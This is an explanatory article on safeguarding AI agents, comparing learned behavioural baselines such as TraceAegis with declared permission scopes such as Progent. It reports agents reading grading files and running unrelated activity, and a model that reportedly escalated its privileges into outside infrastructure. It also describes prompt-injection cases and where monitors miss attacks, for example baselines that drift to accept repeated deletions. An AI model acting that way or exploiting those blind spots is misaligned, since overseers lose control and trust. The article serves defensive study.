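# Learned behavioural baselines and declared permission scopes as safeguards for AI agents

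## How agents act, and two ways to guard them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Because these calls change things outside the conversation, they can do damage that text alone cannot, and two kinds of safeguard are used to limit that risk. A learned behavioural baseline uses an agent's past behaviour to establish what is normal for it and flags departures. A declared permission scope lists in advance what the agent may do and blocks everything else, regardless of its past behaviour. Both ideas predate AI agents. Behavioural baselines come from anomaly detection in computer security, and permission scopes come from the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires.

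### The loop of model, tool call and result

The model inside an agent requests operations, and other code runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a specification of its inputs, and the model outputs a structured request to use one. The result is added to the conversation, and the application sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and notes that a single user request could set off hundreds of tool calls.

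A customer-support agent might work on one ticket at a time. It is allowed to read the ticket and the record of that ticket's customer, refund up to $50, and email that customer. Suppose a customer writes that a $30 lamp arrived broken. The agent fetches the ticket, then fetches the customer's record and finds the order there, issues a $30 refund, and sends an email. If it makes one call at a time, the session takes four tool calls and five passes through the model, the last of which produces the closing message. The recorded sequence of calls and results is the session's trace.

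The customer wrote one of those results, the ticket. Its text enters the conversation alongside the company's own instructions, so a malicious ticket can steer the next call, an attack known as prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an email inbox is likewise both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. The model may also choose badly without an attacker. In either case, a safeguard can stop the action only between the model's request and its execution.

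### Permission and assignment

The helpdesk software carries out the agent's calls because they arrive with a valid credential, usually a token that belongs to a service account. Suppose the company in the example created that account for the whole support team, so it can read every customer record, refund any amount and delete records. The agent's *technical permission* (what the platform will let it do) then covers all of this, but its *assignment* (what someone asked and authorised it to do for this task) covers only one ticket and one customer.

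Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, argues that this gap is normal in shared infrastructure, because organisations grant permissions by role and seldom change them, while assignments vary by task and change hourly. For example, an agent whose ticket concerns one pipeline may use a release-system service account that can cancel any job in the project. Kanchi counts as a violation any action that changes something and that the platform permits but the instructions do not assign. Such a violation does not require a stolen password. Surapani and colleagues observe that the party that chose the action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be different, so a valid token does not show whether anyone delegated that particular action.

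A prompt does not settle what an agent is authorised to do. A company can tell the model that it is a support agent and should access only the current customer's data, and a good model will mostly comply. But *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's technical capabilities, its assigned role, and the authority declared by its principal (the person or body it acts for), and holds that neither capability nor role can enlarge that authority. For example, an agent assigned the role of research analyst may still be able to place an order, but that ability does not give it the authority to do so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly recommends that tools separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended.

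### Where a company can record or stop a call

The most natural place for a check is a tool gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the enforcement point on the agent's action, whereas classical designs put it between a user and a resource. The gateway can therefore stop an agent from sending a message or moving funds even if the agent has lawful access to the data. In that design, the gateway allows the call, denies it or routes it to a human for review, and it logs every decision. It also receives the call in a meaningful form, such as a request to the refund function for $30 on a specific ticket.

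The operating system is a second place to enforce limits on an agent. It can confine the agent's program to certain files and processes, but it cannot recognise a refund. Network controls can block unknown servers, but refunds to the right and wrong customers go to the same payment service. Some agents, however, work a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, think it makes no sense to write rules at that level, since a click at some position on the screen could mean anything. They point to a sandbox called ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that the clicks produce. For a browser agent, then, the network traffic may be more informative than the tool calls.

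It is easy to overestimate how many of an agent's actions a safeguard covers. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex applies only to the tool that runs shell commands; tools that a user connects from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own machines, and several searches may finish before the customer's application receives anything. A gateway on the customer's side can log those searches afterwards but is usually too late to block one, although the customer can choose not to enable the tool. Baselines have the same gaps because they can draw only on calls that some component recorded.

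### Baseline and declared scope

A *baseline* is a statistical or rule-like description of an agent's normal behaviour, which software builds from the agent's past traces. An *anomaly* is behaviour that departs from the baseline by more than a set threshold, whether or not it is harmful. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a 2007 handbook from the US standards institute, describes this method for computer networks. The system watches typical activity over a training period, usually days and sometimes weeks, and condenses it into a profile, which might record that web traffic takes up 13% of bandwidth in working hours. It then compares current activity with thresholds related to that profile. For the support agent, the profile might hold the number of refunds per hour, their usual size, and which calls tend to follow which.

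A *declared scope* specifies which tools, arguments and resources an agent may use, and is fixed before the agent acts. The support agent's four permissions are an example. A *reference monitor* outside the model enforces the scope by checking every action against it before the action runs. The US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. A second language model used as the monitor would be hard to analyse and test in this way. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a probabilistic monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

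The two safeguards differ formally in their inputs. Let *a* be a proposed tool call, *c* the current session (the ticket and the calls so far), *H* the agent's past traces and π the written policy. A baseline computes a score *s*(*a*, *c*, *H*) and reports an anomaly when the score exceeds a threshold τ. A scope check computes *g*(*a*, *c*, π) and returns "allow" or "refuse". Because *g* does not depend on *H*, a scope check gives the same answer to the same call in the same circumstances, however often the call has been made before, until someone rewrites π.

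A deliberately crude baseline makes the role of *H* visible. Say the support platform exposes five functions: read a ticket, read a customer record, refund, email and delete a customer record. The baseline estimates the probability of a call to function *f* as

(*n_f* + 1) / (*N* + 5),

where *n_f* counts the past calls to *f* and *N* counts all past calls; the added 1 keeps an unused function from having probability zero. The anomaly score is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, in bits, and the threshold is 10 bits. After 9,995 calls without a deletion, the first deletion has probability 1 in 10,000 and scores 13.3 bits, so it raises an alert. Now let the deletions continue, one after another, while nobody responds to the alerts or strikes these calls from the record. By the tenth deletion the estimate has risen to 10 in 10,009, the score has dropped just below 10 bits, and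 the alerts stop. A scope check that omits deletion refuses the tenth exactly as it refused the first.

Real baselines are much richer than this, and not all of them drift. NIST distinguishes dynamic profiles, which adjust constantly to new events, from static ones, which stay the same until regenerated. A static profile also produces stable results for a while, but those results depend on what the agent did during the training period, even if no one ever decided that behaviour was acceptable.

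A written policy can also take account of what has happened earlier, for instance by capping the day's refunds at $500. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines a policy as a deterministic function that takes the agent, its path so far, the proposed action and some shared state, and outputs the probability of a violation. An auditor with the same inputs can therefore reproduce the decision. By contrast, *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) classes the widely used policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar as stateless, since they evaluate each request against a snapshot of the policy without access to the agent's execution history. A daily cap depends on the past because it uses a running total, but the cap itself stays at $500 however often the agent has tried to exceed it, whereas with a learned baseline, past behaviour also sets the standard.

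### Detection and prevention

How a safeguard decides that something is wrong is a separate question from what happens next. People often combine the two when they describe the choice as one between a baseline that raises an alarm and a scope that blocks. NIST separates them. An intrusion detection system looks for signs of incidents, and an intrusion prevention system can also try to stop them. Administrators can usually turn the prevention features off, which leaves a detector.

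Safeguards based on an agent's history or on a written scope can either block actions or only record them. *Agent Control Protocol* describes a history-based check that blocks requests as anomalies accumulate. In a test with 500 requests, it approved the first two, escalated the third and issued its first outright denial at the eleventh. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a baseline for every AI agent in an organisation. Deviations would trigger an alert, restricted access or human review, depending on severity. In the "soft" mode of Kanchi's experiments, a written scope is used only for recording. An agent's action on another agent's resources succeeds, and a detector that uses no model compares the log with the written assignments.

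There are reasons why baselines usually trigger alerts while scopes block calls. An anomaly score is a matter of degree and does not directly measure harm, so operators hesitate to let it interrupt work, whereas a call outside a written list is a definite breach and easy to refuse on the spot. A baseline may also detect a problem too late to prevent it. If a pattern only emerges over eleven requests, the first ten may already have caused damage, and an alert about a sent email cannot reverse the sending. Still, comparing an alerting baseline with a blocking scope varies both the safeguard and the response, so if the scope performs better, part of its advantage may come from the blocking.

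### Four failures

One safeguard may catch a harmful action by the support agent that the other misses, depending on whether the agent's record contains earlier instances of the action and whether the declared scope permits it.

| | Outside the declared scope | Inside the declared scope |
|---|---|---|
| **New to the agent's record** | It deletes a customer record. Both a baseline and a scope check could catch this. | It makes its first refund to a customer who asked for none. Only a baseline could catch this. |
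| **Familiar from the agent's record** | It reads the records of customers unconnected with the ticket, as it has done for months. Only a scope check could catch this. | It makes a routine refund to the wrong claimant. Neither could catch this. |

"Could" here means in principle, if each safeguard is implemented competently. A baseline can flag the unrequested refund as new only if it records whether the ticket contains a request for money. If it tracks only the number and size of refunds, a $40 refund looks like thousands of others. An agent can spend months reading other customers' records if the service account permits it and no monitor enforces the scope. If the agent has always browsed freely, a baseline has no change to flag, and stopping would look more anomalous than continuing.

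The wrong claimant is someone who opens a ticket about a purchase that another person made. The agent reads the ticket, refunds less than $50 and emails the person who wrote in, all within its four permissions. The scope allows this partly because of how the company drafted it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that permissions name people as well as resources, since access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel someone else's meeting. A scope that allowed refunds only to the verified buyer would move this failure into the left-hand column, provided the platform can establish who the buyer is. To catch the unrequested refund, the scope would have to make a genuine request a condition of payment, and something would have to read the ticket and judge whether it contains one.

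## The case for baselines learned from behaviour

The support agent's written permissions allow any refund of less than $50, even one that no customer asked for. Advocates of learned baselines base their case on actions like this. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security company Securonix, argues that access controls establish whether an identity may perform an action but are less useful for judging whether the action makes sense in context. An agent may suddenly retrieve far more data than usual, open unfamiliar repositories or call tools it rarely uses without any change in its permissions, and only a comparison with its past behaviour can reveal the difference.

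Security teams faced this problem with human users before they faced it with AI agents. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, some of the most damaging incidents come from people with legitimate access, either insiders or outsiders who have taken over a real account. An agent under prompt injection is like a stolen account, because its credentials are genuine but an attacker chooses how to use them.

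Another argument for learned baselines is that nobody can list every bad action in advance. In their paper on *TraceAegis*, a detection system from the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) object that comprehensive rules take a great deal of manual effort and still leave gaps. A working agent produces examples of good behaviour all day, and a baseline can be learned from these alone.

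Bayes' rule gives an exact form to the claim that a departure from habit is evidence. An alert multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by

P(alert | harmful) / P(alert | harmless).

If a learned baseline raises an alert for half of all harmful sessions and only 1% of harmless ones, an alert multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 50. A scope check allows every action inside the scope, harmful or not, so its result doesn't change the odds of harm for those actions. The factor of 50 depends on harmful sessions looking different from ordinary ones, and the odds after an alert also depend on how rare harmful sessions are.

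Several of the people who make this case sell behavioural analytics. Securonix does, and so does Exabeam, whose field chief information security officer wrote TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. Neither that article nor Hunt proposes abandoning permissions. The article presents monitoring as a complement to policy enforcement, and Hunt accepts that a deviation may be just a legitimate change in how people use an agent. Hunt's argument is stronger than his most dramatic example, an incident in which an OpenAI model under test reportedly chained vulnerabilities, escalated its privileges and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that escalates its privileges has gone beyond what anyone permitted, so the incident is poor evidence that permitted actions need a baseline.

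### From user profiles to agent profiles

Dorothy Denning described the general form of the method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, matches each new log entry to its profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. The premise is that someone who breaks into a system will use it abnormally.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues shifted profiling from users to programs. They chose programs that run with full administrative rights, because these can do the most damage and have a narrow, stable range of behaviour. Their method records which system calls follow which within a short window. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. The method carries over easily to tool calls.

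Suppose the support agent's normal traces come in two kinds. In one it reads the ticket, reads the customer record, refunds and emails. In the other the customer only has a question, so it reads the ticket, reads the record and emails. With a window that looks two calls ahead, the database of normal behaviour is this:

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Read record | Refund, email |
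| Read record | Refund, email | Email |
| Refund | Email | none |

Now the agent reads a ticket, issues a refund, reads the order record and sends an email, so it pays before looking up the order. For a trace of *L* calls and a window that looks *k* calls ahead, the number of pairs to check is *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2), here 2 × (4 − 1.5) = 5. Four of the five are missing from the table, including a refund directly after reading a ticket. The mismatch rate is therefore 80%, although the agent is permitted to make all four calls. The unrequested refund, by contrast, scores zero because its calls follow the usual order and the method ignores the calls' arguments and the ticket's contents.

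Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a mail program with several known security holes. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, these reduced to a database of about 1,500 entries, and virtually no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 or so calls. Successful attacks then differed from normal behaviour by small but clear margins. At the same window size, 1.5% to 4.2% of pairs of calls were new during an attack that overwrote part of the running program, and 0.3% were new during one that abused an old mail alias. The researchers set no alarm threshold. Whenever their normal messages produced a mismatch, they added it to the database, which partly explains why normal mail showed no mismatches. They left a mail server in regular use for later study.

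Ko, Fink and Levitt had already taken the rival approach, writing formal specifications of the system calls and parameters that a privileged program may use. Forrest and colleagues contrast their own work with this and claim that traces avoid the need to work out a specification, because one only has to run the program and record it. They concede that their method would almost certainly miss an intruder who uses another person's account, and suggest user profiles for that case.

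Companies now call such profiles user and entity behaviour analytics, where an "entity" may be a machine or a service account. The detection system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), for example, keeps baselines for each entity in 16 categories. It alerts when a pair appears for the first time, such as a job contacting a new outside server, or when a volume is far from its mean.

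Baselines designed for human users do not transfer directly to AI agents. TechRadar's article points out that activity at 3 a.m. may be suspicious in an employee but means little for an agent that works around the clock, and that an agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds. Hunt nevertheless includes unusual operating times among the signs to watch. The two positions are compatible if each agent is compared with its own past behaviour, as both recommend. A night-time session would then be unusual for an agent that runs only when a human colleague starts it, but not for the support agent.

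### Features, windows and thresholds

Somebody has to choose what a baseline measures, and the choice can decide whether it works. Say the support agent handles 40 tickets an hour on average and issues 8 refunds, with a standard deviation of 3. A *z*-score expresses how many standard deviations a value lies from its mean:

*z* = (value − mean) / standard deviation.

With a threshold of 3, the monitor alerts when the agent issues more than 17 refunds an hour. One afternoon the agent issues 14 refunds on only 25 tickets because several tickets contain hidden instructions. The score is (14 − 8)/3 = 2, so the monitor does not alert. On the first working day after a holiday, the agent issues 18 refunds on 90 tickets. That is a normal proportion, but the score is 3.3, so the monitor alerts.

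A better feature is the share of tickets that end in a refund. Suppose its mean is 0.20 and its standard deviation is 0.06. The manipulated afternoon has a share of 0.56 and scores 6, while the busy day has a share of 0.20 and scores 0. Both versions use the same data, but the second does better because its designer knew that refunds rise with tickets. Designing it took knowledge of the business as much as of statistics. *Rising From the Ashes* lists this kind of work among the reasons behavioural detection is hard to run at scale, since each user's normal behaviour shifts and analysts who know the organisation must keep tuning the models.

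The length of the learning window also matters. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a behavioural detector on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with prompt injections. A single run there has three to five calls, which is too short for behavioural modelling, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls and generated 24 such sessions to train each simulated user's profile. Even so, the detector starts scoring only at the twentieth event and is active on 61% of events. The support agent's session has four calls, so it would end well before scoring began. A baseline for it would have to cover many tickets, and a newly installed agent has no earlier tickets to learn from.

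The final issue is how to update the profile. A static profile will keep flagging a new product line for months, while a dynamic one can come to treat misconduct as normal, as with the repeated deletions. Profiles commonly give recent data more weight than old data, and the weight on the newest reading determines how quickly older data loses influence.

### A monitor that combines several measures

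Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, an independent researcher's paper, describes a monitor with both adaptive thresholds and a joint score. It tracks around 15 measures, converts each to a *z*-score over a rolling window (80 readings by default), and groups them into five scores: capability, robustness, safety, human factors and cost. Each of the five has a moving reference value θ, which the monitor updates with every new score *S*:

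θ(*t*) = λ*S*(*t*) + (1 − λ)θ(*t* − 1), with λ = 0.25 by default.

The system raises an alert when the score *S* is too many standard deviations from the reference θ. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there. The reference moves to 1 immediately, leaving a gap of 3. The gap falls to 2.25 at the next reading and to about 0.2 after ten readings. A lasting change, whether it is a new product line or a compromised agent, therefore shows up clearly only at first.

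The second test looks at all five scores together. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a combination of values lies from the average combination, allowing for how the values normally move together:

*D*² = (**S** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**S** − **μ**).

Here **S** is the list of current scores, **μ** their means and **Σ** their covariance matrix. In the refund example, which has two measures, suppose refunds and tickets per hour have a correlation of 0.6 and tickets have a standard deviation of 10. Fourteen refunds on 55 tickets (*z*-scores of 2 and 1.5) give a *D*² of about 4, while fourteen refunds on 25 tickets (2 and −1.5) give about 15. If the values follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary hours exceed 9.2, so the second hour is anomalous and the first is not, although no single value was extreme in either hour. The distance reflects the link between refunds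 and tickets found in the data, so an engineer does not have to think of the ratio.

Shukla reports that the monitor detected simulated goal drift, in which agents gradually depart from their specification, in 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. Its false-positive rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed thresholds. These figures are averages over ten runs. The 0.9% rate applies only to one particular setting. When the monitor catches 95% of anomalies across all types, its false-positive rate is 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed thresholds.

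Shukla collected 8,400 events over two weeks from an assistant in production use, and two people labelled the anomalies with good agreement, but the paper gives no separate results for these events, so they add little to the evidence. The simulated figures are also slightly inconsistent. The text gives the gain over a monitor that uses only moving averages as 1.6 to 3.3 seconds across anomaly types, but the results for goal drift show a gain of 4.2 seconds. The method clearly illustrates how adaptive baselines work, but there is little evidence that it would protect a real agent.

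### How TraceAegis builds a profile

Averages and distances don't show whether an agent acted in a sensible order or for a sensible reason. TraceAegis tries to learn both, using only the tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order. A gateway can record all of these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of the two agents that Liu and colleagues built for their tests helps patients prepare for a clinic visit. It fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, uses a triage tool to find which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs the orthopaedic and psychiatric checklists, which the agent may fetch in either order.

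TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has held in any normal trace. Both checklist tools have come third at some point, so both go on level 3. Tools on the same level may run in any order. The program then rechecks every trace, lowers any level number that does not fit with its neighbours, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Next it cuts each trace into *execution units*, each with one tool from each level. The trace "keywords, triage, orthopaedics, psychiatry" becomes two units, "keywords, triage, orthopaedics" and "keywords, triage, psychiatry". The clinic has 18 departments, so a patient can visit two of them in 306 ways, counting order. A profile of complete traces would need an example of each, but 18 units cover them all.

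The structural check splits each new trace into units in the same way and looks for each one among the normal units. If an agent fetches a checklist before consulting the triage tool, the resulting unit isn't among them, so TraceAegis flags it.

A trace that passes goes on to the semantic check. During profiling, a language model turns each past unit into a small rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules, so that one rule covers both knee pain and arm pain. A language model then compares the conditions in each unit of the new trace with the rule for that unit. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails. To pass, a trace needs only one similar pair of conditions per step, and extra or missing items do not count against it.

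The result is much like a declared scope, in that it lists permitted sequences with conditions attached and a person could read and edit it, but nobody decided what it should permit. By design, further data can add relationships to the profile but cannot remove any. If the agent called the orthopaedic checklist first in a single training trace, the algorithm would put that tool and both triage tools on the same level, and their order would no longer matter. Not having to write rules is therefore a benefit only if someone has made sure that the training traces are clean.

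### How well it detects, and on what traces

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer, using 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each. *Precision* is the share of flagged traces that were abnormal, *recall* is the share of abnormal traces that were flagged, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. The results below are with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model.

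| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.940 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| Clinic, TraceAegis | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| Procurement, DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.950 | 0.757 | 0.842 |
| Procurement, TraceAegis | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.932 |

The paper's introduction gives F1 scores of 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement, which appears to swap the two. Most of the improvement over the model alone is in recall. The scores also depend on which model is used. With Gemma-3-27B, the smallest one tested, TraceAegis reached only 0.81 and 0.74.

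Liu and colleagues also tested the contribution of each part of the system by removing it. The full-system scores in these tests match those for the clinic. Without the levels and units, F1 for the two best models fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. Without the semantic rules, it fell only to 0.908 and 0.892 respectively, which suggests that cutting traces into recurring units contributes more to the system's accuracy than the semantic rules do.

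The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces per scenario. If that was the split, TraceAegis wrongly flagged between 10 and 23 of the 300 benign traces with the two best models, or roughly 3% to 8%. Precision can exceed 0.9 at that rate because half of the test traces were abnormal. In real sessions, where attacks are rare, the same detector would have much lower precision.

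The abnormal traces were also fairly favourable to the method. Half came from tasks outside the agent's purpose, such as searching for sensitive files, or from tool responses containing instructions to ignore the previous command. For the other half, the researchers broke the relationship that the semantic rules record, for example by having the triage tool send a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Benign clinic traces average 4.67 calls, against 3.41 for the first kind of abnormal trace and 6.63 for the second, so the number of calls alone would have given a monitor some evidence that a trace was abnormal.

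The benign test traces very probably resembled the training traces. All came from the same agent with the same fixed workflow, on tasks that the researchers wrote, and the paper does not describe how they divided the traces between profiling and testing. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Zavrak trained detectors on agent sessions from 80 different tasks and measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that used only tool names, a hash of the arguments and response lengths scored 0.898 when training and test sessions could share tasks, but 0.640 when they could not, so most of its apparent ability to detect attacks came from recognising tasks. The score fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891, when the detector also used the text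 of arguments and responses. Zavrak's detectors learned from labelled attacks, so they are not baselines in the strict sense, but unfamiliar tasks are at least as much of a problem for a baseline, because it flags whatever is unfamiliar.

A red-team exercise at a technology company tested TraceAegis under more realistic conditions. The target was an agent, already in production, that searches software for vulnerabilities in five stages. The testers worked in a sandbox and hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch from a code repository. The instructions made it write its report before running the verification step, or run a script that opened an outside connection in place of an ordinary link. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such path anomalies, or 94%. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm figure for the exercise. The workflow is so regular that a person could have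 written the rule "verify before reporting" in a minute. With a learned profile, nobody had to think of the rule, which matters more for an agent with hundreds of workflows than for one with five stages.

### Detectors from 2026

Later work has mostly widened what a monitor examines. Zavrak found that attacks on tool-using agents mostly change the content of calls and leave the pattern of tools intact, so a monitor that cannot read arguments and responses misses most of the signal. Even with access to both, one of his better detectors caught 37% of cases in which the attacker had altered only a tool's input, for example by substituting one file path for another, against 87% when both input and output had changed. Sending a refund to the wrong account would be an input-only change. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) mentions a method that judges each proposed tool call alongside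 the user's request and the interaction history. A method like this could catch the unrequested refund.

Gateway logs also leave out what happens inside a call, since one shell command may start several programs. *AgentSpy* (2026) records system calls, as Forrest and colleagues did, along with network traffic, for every process an agent starts. The commands, files and hosts involved were enough to distinguish runs on different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. Among runs that had passed all their tests, the records showed activity unrelated to the task in 18% and the agent reading the grading files in 7%. A separate attack detector flagged four of five categories of attack without false alerts, but it checks for actions an agent must never take, so this result supports written prohibitions as much as learned profiles.

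A monitor must be fast to act before a call runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) uses a small neural network that takes 32 milliseconds, whereas language models acting as judges took 556 to 734 milliseconds. It reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. Test data remain a weak point for the whole field. *TrajAD* (2026), which checks an agent's steps at intervals while it works, assembled its own dataset because it found none that contrasted normal runs with anomalous ones.

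A baseline can also come from sources other than an agent's own past. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of runs, such as the same model's runs on several benchmarks, and highlights actions that are unusually common in one group. A person then decides whether those actions are misconduct. This could help with an agent that has behaved badly from the start, provided that its peers have not.

Steps that an agent leaves out are harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) observes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because what remains looks like ordinary text and tool use. Its detector compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs. The shape of a run is sometimes not enough to reveal an omission. If the support agent promises a customer a refund and never issues it, it reads the ticket, reads the record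 and sends an email, exactly as it does when a customer only has a question.

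## The case for declared scopes checked on every action

The support agent's written permissions are complete on its first morning, before there are any traces to learn from. They do not include deleting customer records, so a monitor can refuse the first deletion the agent attempts without earlier deletions to compare it with or a theory of why an agent might delete records. Supporters of declared scopes argue that a rule refusing every action that was not granted therefore also covers failures that nobody foresaw. The rule applies consistently, so a company can test it before relying on it. The monitor also refuses the call before it runs, so there is no damage to repair.

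A declared scope limits an agent to the listed calls, and this limit holds whether a bad call comes from an attacker, a software fault or the model's own poor judgement. The scope does not make the listed calls harmless, and it cannot make an agent issue a refund that it has promised.

### From shared computers to agents

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people use at once. One is least privilege, which mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also shortens investigations, because only a few programs could have misused any given privilege.

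Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system starts from no access and lists the conditions for granting it. Saltzer and Schroeder defend this by considering what happens when someone makes a mistake. If the company forgets to list a call that the support agent needs, work stops and someone complains the same day. If the company instead lists the forbidden calls and forgets one, everything keeps working, and the gap can stay open for years. A learned baseline has the same weakness as the list of forbidden calls, because it allows everything except what scores as abnormal, and a call it wrongly allows raises no alert.

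The two also considered relying on records that reveal a break-in afterwards, but thought this rarely suited computers because a clever intruder may be able to undo both the damage and the record of it. An alert from a baseline has the same weakness if the agent can alter its own log.

Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt applied written permissions to program monitoring in 1997, continuing the work on specifications that Forrest and colleagues had contrasted with their own. The project's web page at the University of California, Davis, *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, explains that detectors of known misuse require someone to find a vulnerability first, and that the vulnerabilities in privileged Unix programs were often subtle and very hard to find. A specification avoids this problem because it describes what the program is supposed to do. If a mail program may write only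 to mailboxes, a write to the password file is a violation whichever bug made it possible. The Davis monitor worked from audit trails, so it detected violations after they had happened. A tool gateway can apply the same kind of rule before an action happens, because each action reaches it as a request.

### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, turn these principles into a policy language for tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For ticket 4821 from customer 310, the support agent's four permissions become four allow rules. The forbid rule at the end is an extra, a company-wide ban on email attachments:

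```
allow   read_ticket   when ticket = 4821
allow   read_record   when customer = 310
allow   refund        when customer = 310 and amount <= 50
allow   send_email    when to = 310
forbid  send_email    when attachments.length > 0
```

When the agent requests a tool call, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules before its allow rules. The first rule whose conditions are met determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule's conditions are met, Progent blocks the call.

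| Requested call | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| refund(customer = 310, amount = 30) | No forbid rule for refunds, and the conditions of the allow rule hold | Runs |
| delete_record(customer = 310) | No rule for this tool | Blocked by default |
| send_email(to = 310, attachments = [orders.csv]) | The forbid rule applies, although the allow rule would match too | Blocked |

No language model takes part in this step, so the wording of a ticket cannot influence it. After a refusal, Progent normally sends the agent an error message with the reason and a request to try other tools or arguments. A rule can instead stop the agent or refer the decision to the user.

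Writing such rules for every ticket would take far too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as tool results come in. Revision is risky, because a tool result may contain an attacker's text. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* permits. A revised policy *P*′ is a *narrowing* if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and a narrowing takes effect at once. Any other revision is an *expansion* and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that *P*′ permits and *P* refuses. If there is no such call, the revision is a narrowing.

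Suppose the agent opens ticket 4821 without knowing who wrote it, under rules that permit record reads, emails and refunds up to $50 for any customer. The ticket is from customer 310, so the drafting model limits the rules to that customer. This change permits nothing new, so it takes effect without approval. If a line in the ticket then leads the drafting model to raise the refund limit to $500, the solver finds a $51 refund that only the new rules permit, and the change waits for approval. Replacing customer 310 with customer 311 also counts as an expansion, even though the permitted types of action and the refund limit stay the same.

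Shi and colleagues call the resulting property *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. The calls that remain may still be the wrong ones. If a malicious ticket leads the drafting model to identify the ticket's writer as customer 999, changing "any customer" to "customer 999" still narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change without asking for approval. The attacker gains nothing that the initial policy did not already permit, which is a good reason to make that policy tight.

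A company can also write fixed rules that apply to every task and take priority over the drafted ones. A fixed ban overrides the policy drafted for the current ticket, and so does a fixed permission. If the company always allows record reads, the rule that restricts the agent to customer 310's record has no effect. A drafted policy cannot lift a fixed ban, but it can allow a call that no fixed rule covers, because Shi and colleagues' algorithm passes such calls to it. The combined policy can therefore permit more than the fixed rules do, although Shi and colleagues state that it never does.

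Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks of agents under prompt injection, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. With it, only 1.0% and 3.9% did. They report that the agent's success on users' own tasks held steady on AgentDojo, with and without attacks, and stayed comparable on ASB.

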